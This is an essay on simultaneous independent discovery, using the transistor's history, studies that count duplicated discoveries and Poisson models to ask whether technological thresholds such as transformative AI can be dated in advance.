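# Simultaneous independent discovery and whether technological thresholds can be dated in advance

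## What counts as an independent discovery and what counts as a threshold

Sociologists of science call a discovery or invention a multiple if two or more people or teams made it independently, and a singleton if only one did. Newton and Leibniz's calculus and Darwin and Wallace's natural selection are familiar multiples, and scholars have collected many others. Since the early twentieth century, sociologists and anthropologists have used such cases to argue against the idea of the lone genius. If several people reach the same result at about the same time, the existing state of knowledge probably mattered more than any one person's gifts.

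Some writers go further and hold that technology arrives when its time has come, and that a careful observer could work out that time beforehand. This would be useful to know about artificial intelligence, where forecasters publish dates for machines that would transform the economy. But it takes a good deal more argument to get from the fact that discoveries have repeated to the claim that somebody could have foreseen their dates. A threshold is a point after which a technology does something important that it could not do before. Advance dating means stating, before anyone crosses a threshold, when the crossing will come and with what margin of error.

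### When two discoveries are the same

Multiple discoveries need not be simultaneous. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963) also counted cases in which a scientist independently rediscovers what someone else found years earlier. Some historians credit both Pappus of Alexandria, around AD 300, and Paul Guldin, in the early seventeenth century, with the theorems that link a solid of revolution to the path of a centre of mass. Because the two worked thirteen centuries apart, their discoveries are not evidence that the theorems became discoverable at a particular time. Only discoveries made close together help date a threshold.

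No two discoveries agree in every detail, so somebody has to decide which differences to ignore. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton counts two discoveries as the same if the discoverers, or peers who know the field, treat them as functional equivalents. This rule is workable, but the people judging often have a stake in the answer. Merton's 1963 paper quotes the surgeon William Halsted, who wrote of his work on cocaine as an anaesthetic that he had anticipated "all of Schleich's work by about six years". Halsted's claim to priority holds only if the two bodies of work were the same. A rival defending a patent, on the other hand, has a motive to argue that two discoveries are different.

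Discoveries are independent if neither party had learned of the other's result, even if the parties had other things in common. Merton took multiples as evidence that scientists far apart are "responding to much the same social and intellectual forces". Two inventors who read the same theory and work with the same purified metal are independent in the historian's sense but not the statistician's, and anyone who calculates probabilities from multiples has to distinguish the two senses.

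### The dates of the transistor

The transistor, a solid device that amplifies or switches electric current, replaced the vacuum tube in most uses. Its history is a good test of these definitions because applying them here requires choosing what almost every term means.

The physicist Julius Lilienfeld applied for a Canadian patent in 1925 and an American one in October 1926 on a three-electrode amplifier made with copper sulphide. Engineers today would call it a field-effect transistor, according to the Computer History Museum's *1926*, because a voltage on one electrode sets up an electric field that controls the current between the other two. Oskar Heil, a German engineer, obtained a British patent on essentially the same principle in 1935. There is no record that either man built a working device.

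In December 1939 William Shockley of AT&T's Bell Telephone Laboratories wrote that a semiconductor amplifier was "in principle possible", but his colleagues tried and got no amplification. Early in 1945 Heinrich Welker, a physicist in the German radar programme, independently arrived at a field-effect design much like Shockley's, and both groups ran tests that spring. Welker found effects orders of magnitude smaller than theory predicted, and Bell Labs did no better (Riordan, 2005, *How Europe Missed The Transistor*). John Bardeen, a theorist at Bell Labs, then proposed that electrons trapped at the surface of the semiconductor shielded its interior from the field.

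A different device eventually worked. *Who Invented the Transistor?* (Laws, 2013) dates it to 16 December 1947, when Bardeen and Walter Brattain pressed two closely spaced gold contacts onto a slab of high-purity germanium and obtained amplification. Bell Labs kept this point-contact transistor secret until 30 June 1948. By then Welker and Herbert Mataré, another veteran of German radar, also had one, in a converted house outside Paris. Mataré had noticed during the war that two metal points on one piece of germanium sometimes influenced each other. He saw sporadic amplification early in 1948 and, with purer germanium from Welker, consistent amplification in June.

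Riordan argues that the French device was an independent invention because Bell's secrecy left Mataré and Welker nothing to copy before July 1948. This is convincing about the device but less so about the details. The date of the first sporadic amplification is Mataré's own estimate, made more than fifty years later, and Welker's note on the theory is undated. The French patent application came six weeks after the American announcement, and Riordan thinks Bardeen and Brattain's published explanation probably influenced its account of the physics. The two teams' work also had a common cause, since the effort to make good crystal rectifiers for radar receivers had yielded much purer germanium on both sides of the war.

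The more broadly a compiler describes an invention, the more multiples they will find, as the transistor shows. If "transistor" means a germanium point-contact amplifier, two teams invented it, one at Bell and one in Paris; IEEE Spectrum's *Brothers of Invention* calls the Paris device "essentially the same thing" as Bell's. If it means the field-effect principle, Lilienfeld, Heil, Shockley and Welker all count, though none of the four had a working example. Laws notes that Lilienfeld's patent was close enough to later field-effect designs to defeat other people's applications. If any solid amplifier counts, the inventors also include Oleg Losev, who got amplification from a zincite crystal in Russia in 1922–23, and Robert Pohl and Rudolf Hilsch, who got it from a potassium bromide crystal in Göttingen in 1938, though only at about one cycle per second.

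A near-success, such as the Göttingen crystal, is an independent attempt that worked in part or would have worked with small changes. A prerequisite is any knowledge, material, instrument or component that an invention cannot work without, as high-purity germanium was for the point-contact device.

Four kinds of date come out of this history.

| Kind of date | What has to happen | The transistor |
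|---|---|---|
| Idea | Someone describes the device and how it should work | 1925–26, Lilienfeld's patent applications |
| First working version | Someone builds one that does the stated job reliably | December 1947 at Bell Labs; June 1948 in Paris |
| Practical use | People outside the laboratory depend on it | 1949 in French telephone lines; December 1952 in a shop product |
| Economy-wide effect | Work and output change across many industries | No agreed year |

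The date at which the transistor came into use depends on which use is counted. Mataré and Welker's transistors were going into the French telephone system by mid-1949, in the thousands according to the Computer History Museum's *1948*, though Riordan describes limited production that May and a first line between Paris and Limoges. The first commercial product, by the museum's account, was a Sonotone hearing aid of December 1952. It cost $229.50 and still had two vacuum tubes beside its one transistor, according to the museum's *1952*. The first transistor radio on sale in the United States followed in October 1954. A forecast at the end of 1947 that transistors would be in use within two years would therefore have been right for French telephones but wrong for products in American shops. The museum's *The Next Generation* traces the chips in computers, phones, cars and appliances back to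 the transistor, but to date its effect on the economy, an economist would first have to choose a measure and a level.

Dawon Kahng, working for John Atalla at Bell Labs, built the first successful field-effect transistor in 1959, thirty-three years after Lilienfeld's American application, and two companies put it on the market in 1964. IEEE-USA InSight attributes the delay to materials, which needed more than fifteen further years of work after the Bell device. The field-effect transistor was the type that changed the economy, and nearly all transistors made today are of this type. The point-contact transistor had worked first, but by the mid-1950s nobody was trying to make it any longer.

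In 1935 S. C. Gilfillan, an American sociologist of invention, published the average gaps between stages of an invention. An average of 176 years passed between the first thought of an invention and the first working machine or patent, then 24 more before practical use, 14 more before commercial success and 12 more before important use. These averages would have been a poor guide to the point-contact transistor, which took between eighteen months and five years to go from working version to practical use. Gilfillan also treated "working machine or patent" as a single date, but for the field-effect transistor the two are a generation apart. Nobody can score a forecast that a technology "will arrive" in a given year unless the forecaster specifies which stage counts as arrival.

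### How the argument arose

Many people have independently had the idea that multiple independent discoveries reveal something about how science advances. Merton traced the idea's ingredients to Francis Bacon, named Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among the many who had since arrived at it, and remarked that the hypothesis was confirmed by its own history. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber made it an academic thesis in his 1917 essay "The Superorganic". He argued that culture develops on a level of its own, above the individuals who carry it, and used simultaneous discoveries as evidence.

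Five years later the sociologists William F. Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", with a list of about 150 cases. According to AcaWiki's brief summary of the paper, they concluded that inventions are inevitable if the preconditions are in place, do not depend on a single inventor, and are "unknowable in advance". If that summary is right, the two people who did most to establish the case for inevitability did not think it made inventions predictable. Ogburn later turned to forecasting the effects of inventions, which can be done for an invention that already exists. Godin's *Innovation Without the Word* (2013) credits Ogburn's concept of cultural lag, the delay before the rest of society adjusts to a new technology, with leading to the study and forecasting of what inventions do to society.

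Gilfillan wanted to forecast the inventions themselves, and in 1937 he published an article called "The Prediction of Invention". He rejected accounts of invention built on heroes and geniuses in favour of an anonymous process. Ballandonne's *Eugenics and the Interwar Approach to Inventors and Invention* adds that he never fully abandoned the idea of the genius, and links this to his lifelong support of eugenics. If invention is anonymous, a forecaster need not know who will make a thing, but knowing that someone will make it doesn't tell the forecaster when.

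Merton gave the thesis its widest form in 1961, when he wrote that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on a University of Turku blog). John Hedley Brooke, in the London Review of Books, explains that a singleton is a discovery others would have made if someone had not made it first, and that if Darwin had not got there, someone else would have, as Wallace very nearly did. Hardly any case could count against so wide a thesis, since any singleton can be explained this way. By 1963 Merton was more guarded, writing that inevitability holds "only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions", because historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others worked on it and failed.

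### Three claims

Forecasting discoveries from the record of simultaneous ones depends on three claims: that different people independently make the same discoveries, that these discoveries would have happened without the people who made them, and that their dates can be predicted. Each claim can be true while the next is false. This section uses the transistor as an example.

Two teams certainly invented the transistor independently. If both succeeded only because wartime radar work had produced pure germanium, then neither would have had a transistor in the 1940s without the war, and the repetition would not be evidence that the invention was inevitable. But the germanium could plausibly have come anyway, since AT&T's engineers already knew in the late 1930s that vacuum tubes would not meet the demand for telephone calls. In that case, someone would have invented a transistor even without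 Bardeen and Brattain, but nobody could have predicted when. Shockley thought an amplifier possible in 1939, yet in the spring of 1945 two groups on opposite sides of the war built what the best theory recommended and got almost no effect, because neither yet knew about the electrons at the surface.

The claim that a discovery "would have happened anyway" also needs a time limit before anyone can test it. Merton held that if a genius's discoveries had stayed unknown, a number of lesser scientists would eventually have made them collectively. The point-contact transistor was invented again after six months. Rediscovery can take much longer when fewer people work on a problem, and Merton warned that if funders cut the number of grants too far, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable" within a given interval. Predicting the date requires further knowledge. *Classics in Historiography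 of Science* points out that physicists may have good grounds to expect a finding without knowing how powerful a collider they need to make it.

### Transformative AI and artificial general intelligence

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky proposed a definition along these lines in 2016. The definition requires an economy-wide effect, so a system in a laboratory does not meet it, however capable it is.

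Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet focused instead on how efficiently a system picks up skills it was not prepared for, so a long list of trained abilities would not be enough. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded systems by how well and how broadly they perform, and counted what a system can do whether or not anybody deploys it. By that definition, AGI arrives with the first working version, which is one reason people can look at the same system and disagree over whether AGI has arrived. A forecaster who expects AGI in the DeepMind sense by 2030 and another who expects transformative AI no earlier than 2045 may not disagree.

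## How often the same discovery is made more than once

To find out whether different people really do make the same discoveries independently, several scholars have tried counting cases. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 in 1922, which they took from histories of science and invention. Robert Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 closely around 1960. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton collected 1,434, dating from 1350 to 1990. Li, Lin and Wu report in *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) that this took him a decade of searching by hand.

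Merton's 1961 paper divides its 264 cases into 179 doublets (two discoverers each), 51 triplets, 17 quadruplets and 17 larger groups, two of which had nine discoverers. The discoveries were less simultaneous than the usual examples suggest. In about a fifth of the cases the discoverers were within a year of each other, and in about a third they were ten years or more apart. Far fewer than 264 cases are therefore useful for dating a threshold.

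### Why a list of cases gives no rate

The compilers could not turn their cases into a rate because none of them knew how many discoveries there were altogether. Merton's 264 multiples would be about a quarter of the total if scientists had made a thousand discoveries worth counting by 1960, but only about 0.03% if they had made a million. The economist Matt Clancy makes the same objection in *How common is independent discovery?*, arguing that examples prove that several people can have the same idea but not how often they do. The growth of the lists from 148 to 1,434 also doesn't mean that multiples were becoming more common, since a compiler who searches for longer will find more of them.

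Lists of multiple discoveries include only the cases that left a record. Of the 36 that Merton and Barber listed from before 1700, 92% had led to a serious fight over priority. The share was 72% in the eighteenth century, 74% in the first half of the nineteenth, 59% in the second half, and 33% in the first half of the twentieth. Merton suggested that as the number of scientists grew, they may have become more aware that someone else was likely to make the same discovery.

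The figures also fit another explanation, which is that disputes leave more documents behind. In the dispute over the calculus, Newton used his position as president of the Royal Society to appoint the committee that judged between him and Leibniz, and he wrote many of its reports himself (Ione, 1999, *Multiple Discovery*). A historian of the seventeenth century will easily find the duplicated discoveries that people fought over, but will probably miss many that nobody disputed. Twentieth-century journals make the undisputed cases much easier to find. If so, the early part of Merton's list is missing an unknown number of multiples, and the falling share of disputes partly reflects how he found his cases.

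### Studies with a denominator

Several researchers have avoided the problem by searching a whole population of projects, papers or patents for duplicates. Clancy's review collects their results.

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, and asked whether anyone had ever published their results before them. Of those surveyed, 63% said this had happened at least once in their careers, and 16% said more than once. When asked about their current work, 1.2% said someone had already anticipated their project. Clancy assumes that the average respondent was halfway through a project and that the risk stays constant throughout. On those assumptions, someone else anticipates about 2.5% of projects before they are finished.

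The career figure is compatible with the much lower project figure. A scientist who takes on forty projects, each with a 2.5% risk, has a 64% chance (1 − 0.975⁴⁰) of losing at least one. The 2.5% may be slightly low, because scientists often drop a project when they learn that a rival has published, and would then no longer report it as current.

Hill and Stein had better data, from structural biology. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit each finished model in the Protein Data Bank, usually in confidence until they publish. The deposits therefore record completed work that rivals could not yet have read, and they cover almost the whole field. Hill and Stein found that 2.9% of proteins in the data for 1999–2017 had more than one independent discoverer, counting closely related proteins as the same. Li and colleagues, who reuse the data, give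 the criterion as a similarity score above 50%. A stricter cut-off would presumably give a lower rate.

Painter and colleagues built a dictionary of the technical terms that papers in evolutionary medicine had used up to 2006, then searched the papers of 2007–2011 for new ones. They found 3,488 new terms that appeared again in a later year. In 197 cases, or 5.6%, more than one paper had introduced the term in the same year. Clancy thinks this is too high, because one author can publish two papers with the same new word, and he guesses that the true figure is nearer 2–3%. A shared term is also weak evidence of a shared discovery, since two biologists who borrow the same word from another field in the same year may do quite different things with it.

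Bikard looked for multiples in citations, reasoning that if later authors keep citing the same two papers together in the same brackets, they probably regard both as sources for the same idea. He found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The paired papers tend to have similar texts and dates, and journals often printed them back to back. The number of pairs is well under 0.1% of PubMed's 29.3 million papers, but most of those papers could not have qualified, because each paper in a pair needed at least five citations and at least three papers citing both had to be available in full text. Clancy does not know how many papers meet these conditions. If only one in a hundred did, the rate would be between 3% and 4%. This uncertainty makes the pairs more useful for studying multiples than for counting them.

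The lowest figure comes from patents. Until 2013, American law awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied first. When two groups applied for essentially the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million applications from 1996 to 2012, since a decision takes a few years, and gets 0.02%. An interference involves at least two applications, so the share of applications involved is nearer 0.04%. Clancy also counts every decision as a duplicate, although the office ruled in 3.5% of cases that there had been no interference. But the count leaves out inventors who found a rival's patent in a search and never applied, and inventors have good reason to search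 before they spend money.

### Potter's count of major inventions

The writer Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, got a very different answer. He started with Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which lists only inventions with a profound, global and enduring effect on history, and kept the roughly 190 that date from 1800 to 1970. He found parallel work on 105 of them (55%). In 72 cases (38%), more than one inventor had succeeded or nearly succeeded.

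The other 33 cases fell short of a near-success. In some, a person had only described the device, and Potter counted the description if it included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Lilienfeld's transistor patent counts, but a remark that a solid amplifier would be useful does not. In others, a person had made a serious attempt along the right lines and failed, as Wilhelm Ostwald did when he tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts before Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded.

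Potter also tried to exclude inventions that were copied. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both vulcanised rubber, but Potter did not treat them as independent because Hancock apparently started after he had obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made. Peter Durand apparently simply patented Nicolas Appert's method of preserving food. Other cases were harder to judge. Werner von Siemens, for example, had access to a publication about Fyodor Pirotsky's electric tram, but nobody knows whether he used it. Potter generally accepted historians' judgments that two efforts were independent, and he says he has probably made some mistakes.

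The share of multiples did not clearly change between 1800 and 1970, although successes and near-successes may have become somewhat rarer in the twentieth century. The share also varied little between electrical, chemical, mechanical, electronic and medical inventions. With only 190 cases, a moderate difference between decades or fields could easily go undetected.

### Why the rates differ

| Count | What counts as the same | How close in time | Share |
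|---|---|---|---|
| US patent interferences | Applications for substantively the same invention | Close enough to contest the patent | 0.02% of applications |
| Hagstrom's survey | The scientist's own judgement | While the project is under way | About 2.5% of projects |
| Hill and Stein | A closely related protein | Before the rival's model is public | 2.9% of proteins |
| Painter and colleagues | The same new technical word | Same year | 5.6% of new words |
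| Potter, successes and near-successes | A device of the same general kind | No fixed limit | 38% of major inventions |
| Potter, any parallel effort | The same, plus plausible descriptions and failed attempts | No fixed limit | 55% of major inventions |

Potter thinks his figure is so high mainly because he looked only at important inventions. Important problems attract more people, who draw on the same materials and techniques and so tend to arrive at similar solutions. For example, many chemists and metallurgists wanted a steel that did not rust, and one history he quotes credits stainless steel to seven men in four countries who did not know of one another.

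Independent evidence supports this. In *Race to the Bottom*, a companion paper on competition in structural biology, Hill and Stein found that more teams compete over proteins whose structures look likely to attract many citations. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big and much less common for other ideas. Potter reports that the earlier studies agree on the direction of the effect but that its size is hard to establish.

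The figures at both ends of the table can therefore be correct, because the inventions they cover can differ in importance. Even if all 190 of Potter's inventions had been multiples, they would be far too few to affect an average over millions of patent applications.

But the counts also allow very different amounts of time. Potter lists the telegraph as a multiple based on a proposal of 1804, working systems around 1809 and 1816, and Samuel Morse's efforts from 1832. Under Hill and Stein's rule, two teams a quarter of a century apart could never count. If Potter's 72 successes and near-successes were spread out in the same way as Merton's cases, only about a fifth of them, or 14, would fall within a year of each other. That is between 7% and 8% of the 190, much closer to Painter's 5.6% than to 38%. The calculation is rough, since Merton's list includes a lot of pure science and Potter's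 is mostly machines and materials, but it suggests that the time allowed explains much of the gap.

Defining an invention broadly also makes it more likely to count as having been made more than once, as it did with the transistor. A patent examiner compares specific claims, so two light bulbs with different filaments need not interfere with each other. Potter, by contrast, asks whether anyone else made a practical incandescent light bulb.

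People also look harder for precursors of famous inventions. Lilienfeld's patent came to light when Bell Labs set out to patent the transistor, and Elisha Gray's telephone became the subject of a lawsuit that cost millions of dollars. Nobody spends that much to find forgotten precursors of minor inventions. Potter would have liked to repeat the exercise on minor inventions but doubts that it is possible, because hardly anyone writes their history. The 38% therefore reflects two effects: important problems tend to attract rivals, and rivals tend to leave a record when the prize turns out to be large. His data cannot separate them.

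If importance produces multiples by attracting competitors, inventions whose value people recognised only afterwards should have fewer. Potter's list includes some of these, such as electrical induction, and he takes the high overall rate of multiples as a sign that such inventions are not missed very often. He calls this weak evidence because he has not sorted the inventions by whether people recognised their importance beforehand.

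### Finding multiples in citations

Two studies from 2025 search millions of papers for multiples. Both identify them by how later authors cite the discoveries, so their results depend on whether citation patterns can show that two discoveries were the same and that neither drew on the other.

Li and colleagues use the disruption index, which divides the papers published after a given paper into those that cite it but none of its references (Nᵢ), those that cite both it and its references (Nⱼ), and those that cite only the references (Nₖ). The index is (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ). It approaches 1 when later authors cite the new paper and stop citing the work it was built on. They argue that a high score means the paper has displaced its own most-cited reference. They take 12,564 papers from 1900–2020 with at least 100 citations and an index above 0.2, and treat papers that displaced the same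 reference as multiples of one another. They pair Alan Turing with Alonzo Church because both reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

To show that this captures sameness, they found that highly disruptive papers had a 62% probability of belonging to the same field as the reference they displace, against 1.5% if displacement were random. But the fields are as broad as molecular biology, and two papers in the same field may overturn the same result in different ways.

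The method is weaker still on independence. In another example, the paper describes Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as having independently proposed the double helix in 1953, the same year as James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs before he and Crick built their model, and Crick had read a report containing her measurements. A shared ancestor in the citation record shows that two teams started from the same earlier work, but not whether information passed between them afterwards. One of the paper's charts is headed "Multiple Discoveries are not independent", because more of the groups are large than a simple chance (Poisson) model predicts.

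The other study, *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025), identifies a further problem with the index. When one of two simultaneous discoverers cites the other, every later paper that cites both moves from Nᵢ to Nⱼ. Peter Higgs cited François Englert and Robert Brout, who had proposed the same mechanism for giving particles mass in 1964. His paper scores −0.27, but would score 0.28 without that citation. The two teams that announced the J/ψ particle on 11 November 1974 cited each other, and one of their papers fell from 0.80 to −0.64. A study that keeps only papers scoring above 0.2 will tend to exclude simultaneous discoverers who cited each other, and these are some of the best cases.

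Kim and colleagues replaced the index with a neural network of the kind used to learn the meanings of words from the words around them. It gives each paper two positions in a mathematical space, one based on the work the paper draws on and the other on the work that draws on it. If later researchers use two papers in the same way, the papers' second positions are close together. Among 332,518 physics papers, the team found 18,417 pairs that were published in the same year and were each other's closest neighbours by this measure.

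They then read the 80 most-cited papers, each with more than 300 citations. In 34 of these, the authors explicitly mentioned a rival's simultaneous result. In another 30, the same authors had spread one finding over two papers. The remaining 16 were neither. The team counts the first two groups together and reports that 64 of the 80, or 80%, were simultaneous discoveries. Only the first group are multiples, which makes 34 of 80, or 43%. So even among the papers that the method should handle best, the fact that later researchers treated two papers alike was a poor guide to whether the papers were independent. The authors' own statements that they had recently learned of similar work established independence, and someone had to read the papers to find them.

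### Whether the historical cases are really the same

Historians know a great deal about each case on the older lists, but they disagree about which differences between inventions matter. In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), the economist Jacob Schmookler objected that the compilers had given distinct inventions the same generic name. The historian of technology Edward Constant made a similar argument in 1978 about steam turbines and water wheels, where inventors grouped under one heading had built quite different machines.

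Potter also counts the steam turbine as a multiple, citing Gustaf de Laval's version of 1882 and Charles Parsons's of 1884, although he notes that they were of different types. De Laval expanded the steam in one step to drive a single wheel at very high speed, which suited a cream separator. Parsons divided the expansion among many rows of blades, so that the shaft turned slowly enough to drive a generator. These are the same invention, made two years apart, if we want to know when a jet of steam would first turn a useful wheel, but de Laval's turbine is not relevant if we want to know when turbines would power cities. Schmookler's objection is therefore decisive against some uses of a listed case but does not affect others.

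The economist Don Patinkin raised a different objection in *Multiple Discoveries and the Central Message* (1983). He argued that people should get credit for a discovery only if it was central to what they were trying to say. Some historians had claimed that Michał Kalecki and a group of Swedish economists independently discovered the main idea of Keynes's *General Theory*. Patinkin compared what each had emphasised and concluded that they had not.

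His rule would remove many near-misses from the lists. As Ione describes, other scientists had seen mould suppress bacteria some fifty years before Alexander Fleming did in 1928, but only Fleming's observation led to antibiotics. A. W. Goodspeed of the University of Pennsylvania and a friend made X-ray pictures six years before Wilhelm Röntgen did, but filed them away. William Crookes noticed that photographic plates fogged near his cathode-ray tubes, and complained to the manufacturer. Some writers have concluded from Goodspeed's and Crookes's experiences that X-rays were a multiple and bound to be found. Ione reports that critics answer that Röntgen investigated what the others had ignored.

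The critics seem right that Goodspeed did not discover X-rays in any useful sense. But his picture shows that the equipment needed to discover them existed at least six years before anyone did. A forecaster in 1889 who knew exactly what apparatus was needed, and that laboratories already had it, would still have predicted the discovery years too early.

Independence can be just as hard to establish, even when everyone is honest. Merton describes how the statistician W. Allen Wallis thought he and his co-author had invented the practice of numbering a book's tables by the page they appear on. A reader wrote that a 1932 handbook had done the same. Wallis replied that he was nearly certain the handbook was in his office, and that he could not recall opening it but might have done so and forgotten. Merton calls this cryptomnesia. Because it can happen, a sincere claim to have known nothing of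 earlier work does not prove independence.

Some cases survive all of these objections. Calculus meets the test of independence, since historians now generally agree that neither Newton nor Leibniz copied the other. It is less clearly a single discovery, because they took different approaches. The J/ψ particle meets both tests. Two teams using different machines found it and announced it on the same day, and their papers appeared in the same journal issue. A list limited to cases this well documented would be much shorter than Merton's, and it would still lack a total number of discoveries to compare them with.

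## What repeated discovery says about timing

A list of multiples leaves out the discoveries that only one person made and those that nobody made. A probability model can estimate how many there were of each, using only the numbers of doublets, triplets and larger groups, but the estimate depends heavily on the model. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price described the simplest such model, in which a crowd of blindfolded people reach up at random into an apple tree. Some apples end up with one hand on them, some with two or three, and some with none. Each apple stands for a discovery open to scientists in some period, and each hand on it for a successful attempt.

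### Pickers and apples

Suppose there are N apples and M pickers, and each picker takes hold of one apple without knowing what the others are doing. Any one picker has a 1/N chance of choosing a particular apple. The probability that exactly k pickers choose it is therefore

C(M, k) × (1/N)^k × (1 − 1/N)^(M − k)

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k pickers out of M. When both numbers are large, only their ratio m = M/N matters, which is the average number of hands per apple. The last factor approaches e^(−m) and the other two together approach m^k / k!, which leaves the Poisson distribution:

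P(k) = e^(−m) m^k / k!

With a thousand pickers and a thousand apples, m is 1. The formula then gives 368 apples that no one reaches for, 368 that one picker reaches for, 184 with two pickers, 61 with three, 15 with four and 4 with more. Merton's list has 179 doublets, 51 triplets, 17 quadruplets and 17 larger groups, for a total of 264. Apart from the larger groups, the model's figures are close to Merton's, even though the model contains no facts about science.

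We can fit the model by dividing P(3) by P(2). Everything cancels except m/3, so we don't need to know how many possible discoveries there were. Merton's ratio of triplets to doublets is 51/179, or 0.285, so m is about 0.85. The model then implies that 43% of possible discoveries go unmade in the period (e^(−0.85)), 36% have one discoverer and 21% have more. To produce 179 doublets, there would have to be about 1,150 possible discoveries, of which 490 go unmade and 420 have one discoverer.

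Simonton concluded that chance is enough to explain multiples, and that they do not show that discoveries are inevitable. Merton had argued, in the 1961 paper that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, that singletons are the cases "requiring special explanation". They require none in the apple model, because when there are about as many hands as apples, most of the apples touched are touched by only one hand. Doublets and triplets also appear in roughly the proportions that Merton found, even though no apple is certain to be touched.

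If discoveries were close to inevitable in this model, the list would contain many more triplets and quadruplets. Suppose scientists had a 99% chance of making each possible discovery within the period. Then e^(−m) would be 0.01, m would be about 4.6, and a typical discovery would have four or five independent discoverers. Alongside 179 doublets, we would expect about 275 triplets and 316 quadruplets, but Merton found 51 and 17.

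Unlike the blindfolded pickers, who never find out that an apple has gone, scientists read journals. Once a result is in print, most rivals stop working on it, so the discoveries they would have made later never become multiples. In a different model, somebody makes every discovery sooner or later, and others repeat it only until the news reaches them. If the number of people who repeat it follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the ratio of triplets to doublets is μ/2 instead of m/3. With this ratio, Merton's figures give a μ of about 0.57.

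This second model predicts about 10 quadruplets and the apple model predicts about 11, so we can hardly distinguish them using Merton's list. Yet the apple model leaves 43% of discoveries unmade, while the second model leaves none. Simonton was right that multiples are compatible with chance and don't show that discoveries are inevitable. But multiples don't show the opposite either, so the 43% is not a finding about science.

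### Why a few discoveries have so many discoverers

Both models fail on the larger groups. The apple model predicts 11 quadruplets and Merton found 17, a difference that could be chance. But it predicts only 2 groups of five or more, and he found 17. The expected number of discoveries with nine discoverers is about 0.0003, and his list has two.

In 2025, Li and colleagues found the same excess in all four collections they examined: Merton's, Simonton's, 880 multiples from the Protein Data Bank and 624 from their own citation data. In each, the number of cases fell with group size roughly as a power law, which gives many more large groups than a Poisson distribution does. Historians might hear of a discovery with nine discoverers more easily than one with two, which would inflate the number of large groups in any list compiled by hand. The protein data are the most useful here because researchers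 deposit nearly all their finished models, whether or not anyone quarrels over them, so this bias can't fully explain the excess.

A likelier cause is that scientists don't choose problems at random, because some problems look more rewarding and easier to solve than others. Hill and Stein found that structural biologists crowd onto the proteins that look likely to be cited most. In the data that Clancy reviews, the protein cluster with the most submissions has almost 50 times as many as the median cluster.

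Even a crude version of this fixes the poor fit. Suppose there are 1,230 ordinary problems that average 0.8 discoverers each, and 28 prominent ones that average five. The number of discoverers per problem follows a separate Poisson distribution in each group, and the last column below adds the two.

| Discoverers | Merton's cases | Equal attention (m = 0.85) | 1,230 ordinary and 28 prominent problems |
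|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 179 | 179 | 179 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Four | 17 | 11 | 14 |
| Five or more | 17 | 2 | 17 |

The numbers 1,230, 28, 0.8 and five were adjusted until the columns agreed, so they are not measurements. The table shows that if about 2% of problems attracted six times the usual attention, that would be enough to produce Merton's long tail. A long tail could also arise in other ways, for example if a new instrument reached many laboratories at once and made several of them likely to succeed together.

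We can learn very little from the fit about problems that hardly anyone works on. Adding 5,000 neglected problems that average 0.05 discoverers each produces only about six more doublets, too few to notice in a list of 179, but it raises the share of possible discoveries that go unmade from 44% to 85%.

Li and colleagues accept that the long tail contradicts the Poisson model but think it supports Merton's main claim, that discoveries are inevitable because they arise from their historical context. The shape of the tail doesn't establish inevitability. For a given average amount of attention, spreading it unequally leaves more discoveries unmade, because the extra people on a popular problem mostly duplicate one another. If researchers choose problems at random, with an average of one researcher per problem and all problems equally popular, 37% of problems attract no one. If a tenth of the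 problems average 5.5 researchers each and the rest average 0.5, the overall average is still one, but 55% attract no one. Li and colleagues also allow that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when breakthroughs happen, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

### How long a missed discovery stays missed

The hazard rate of a discovery is the probability per unit of time that somebody makes it, given that nobody has yet. If the rate stays at h per year, the probability that nobody has made the discovery after T years is (1 − h)^T.

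Clancy uses this formula to turn the rates of duplication into delays. He imagines a researcher who needs a year to complete a project and has a 2–3% chance of losing it to a rival during that year. If the researcher gives up, Clancy assumes that rivals still have a 2–3% chance of success each year, which leaves a 54–67% chance that nobody has found the idea 20 years later. If the project takes two years instead of one, the same risk is spread over twice the time, and the chance that the idea remains undiscovered rises to 74–82%. Important ideas attract more people, so he also tries a rate of 10% a year for them, which lowers that chance to 12%.

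Clancy also uses patents to make a rough estimate over a longer period. Of 1.4 million American patents issued between 1999 and 2007, examiners cited about 14% as grounds for rejecting a later application that was not new enough. He estimates that at most 57% of these rejections were serious enough to defeat the application. That implies that at most about 8% of patents are reinvented in a decade, or 0.8% a year. He is hesitant to rely on this figure because some of the rejected applicants may have been adapting a patent they had read, while other inventors searched the records first and never applied.

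| Hazard rate per year | Basis | Chance nobody has found it after 20 years | Years until the chance is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | Rejected patent applications | 85% | 86 |
| 1–1.5% | 2–3% per two-year project | 74–82% | 46–69 |
| 2–3% | 2–3% per one-year project | 54–67% | 23–34 |
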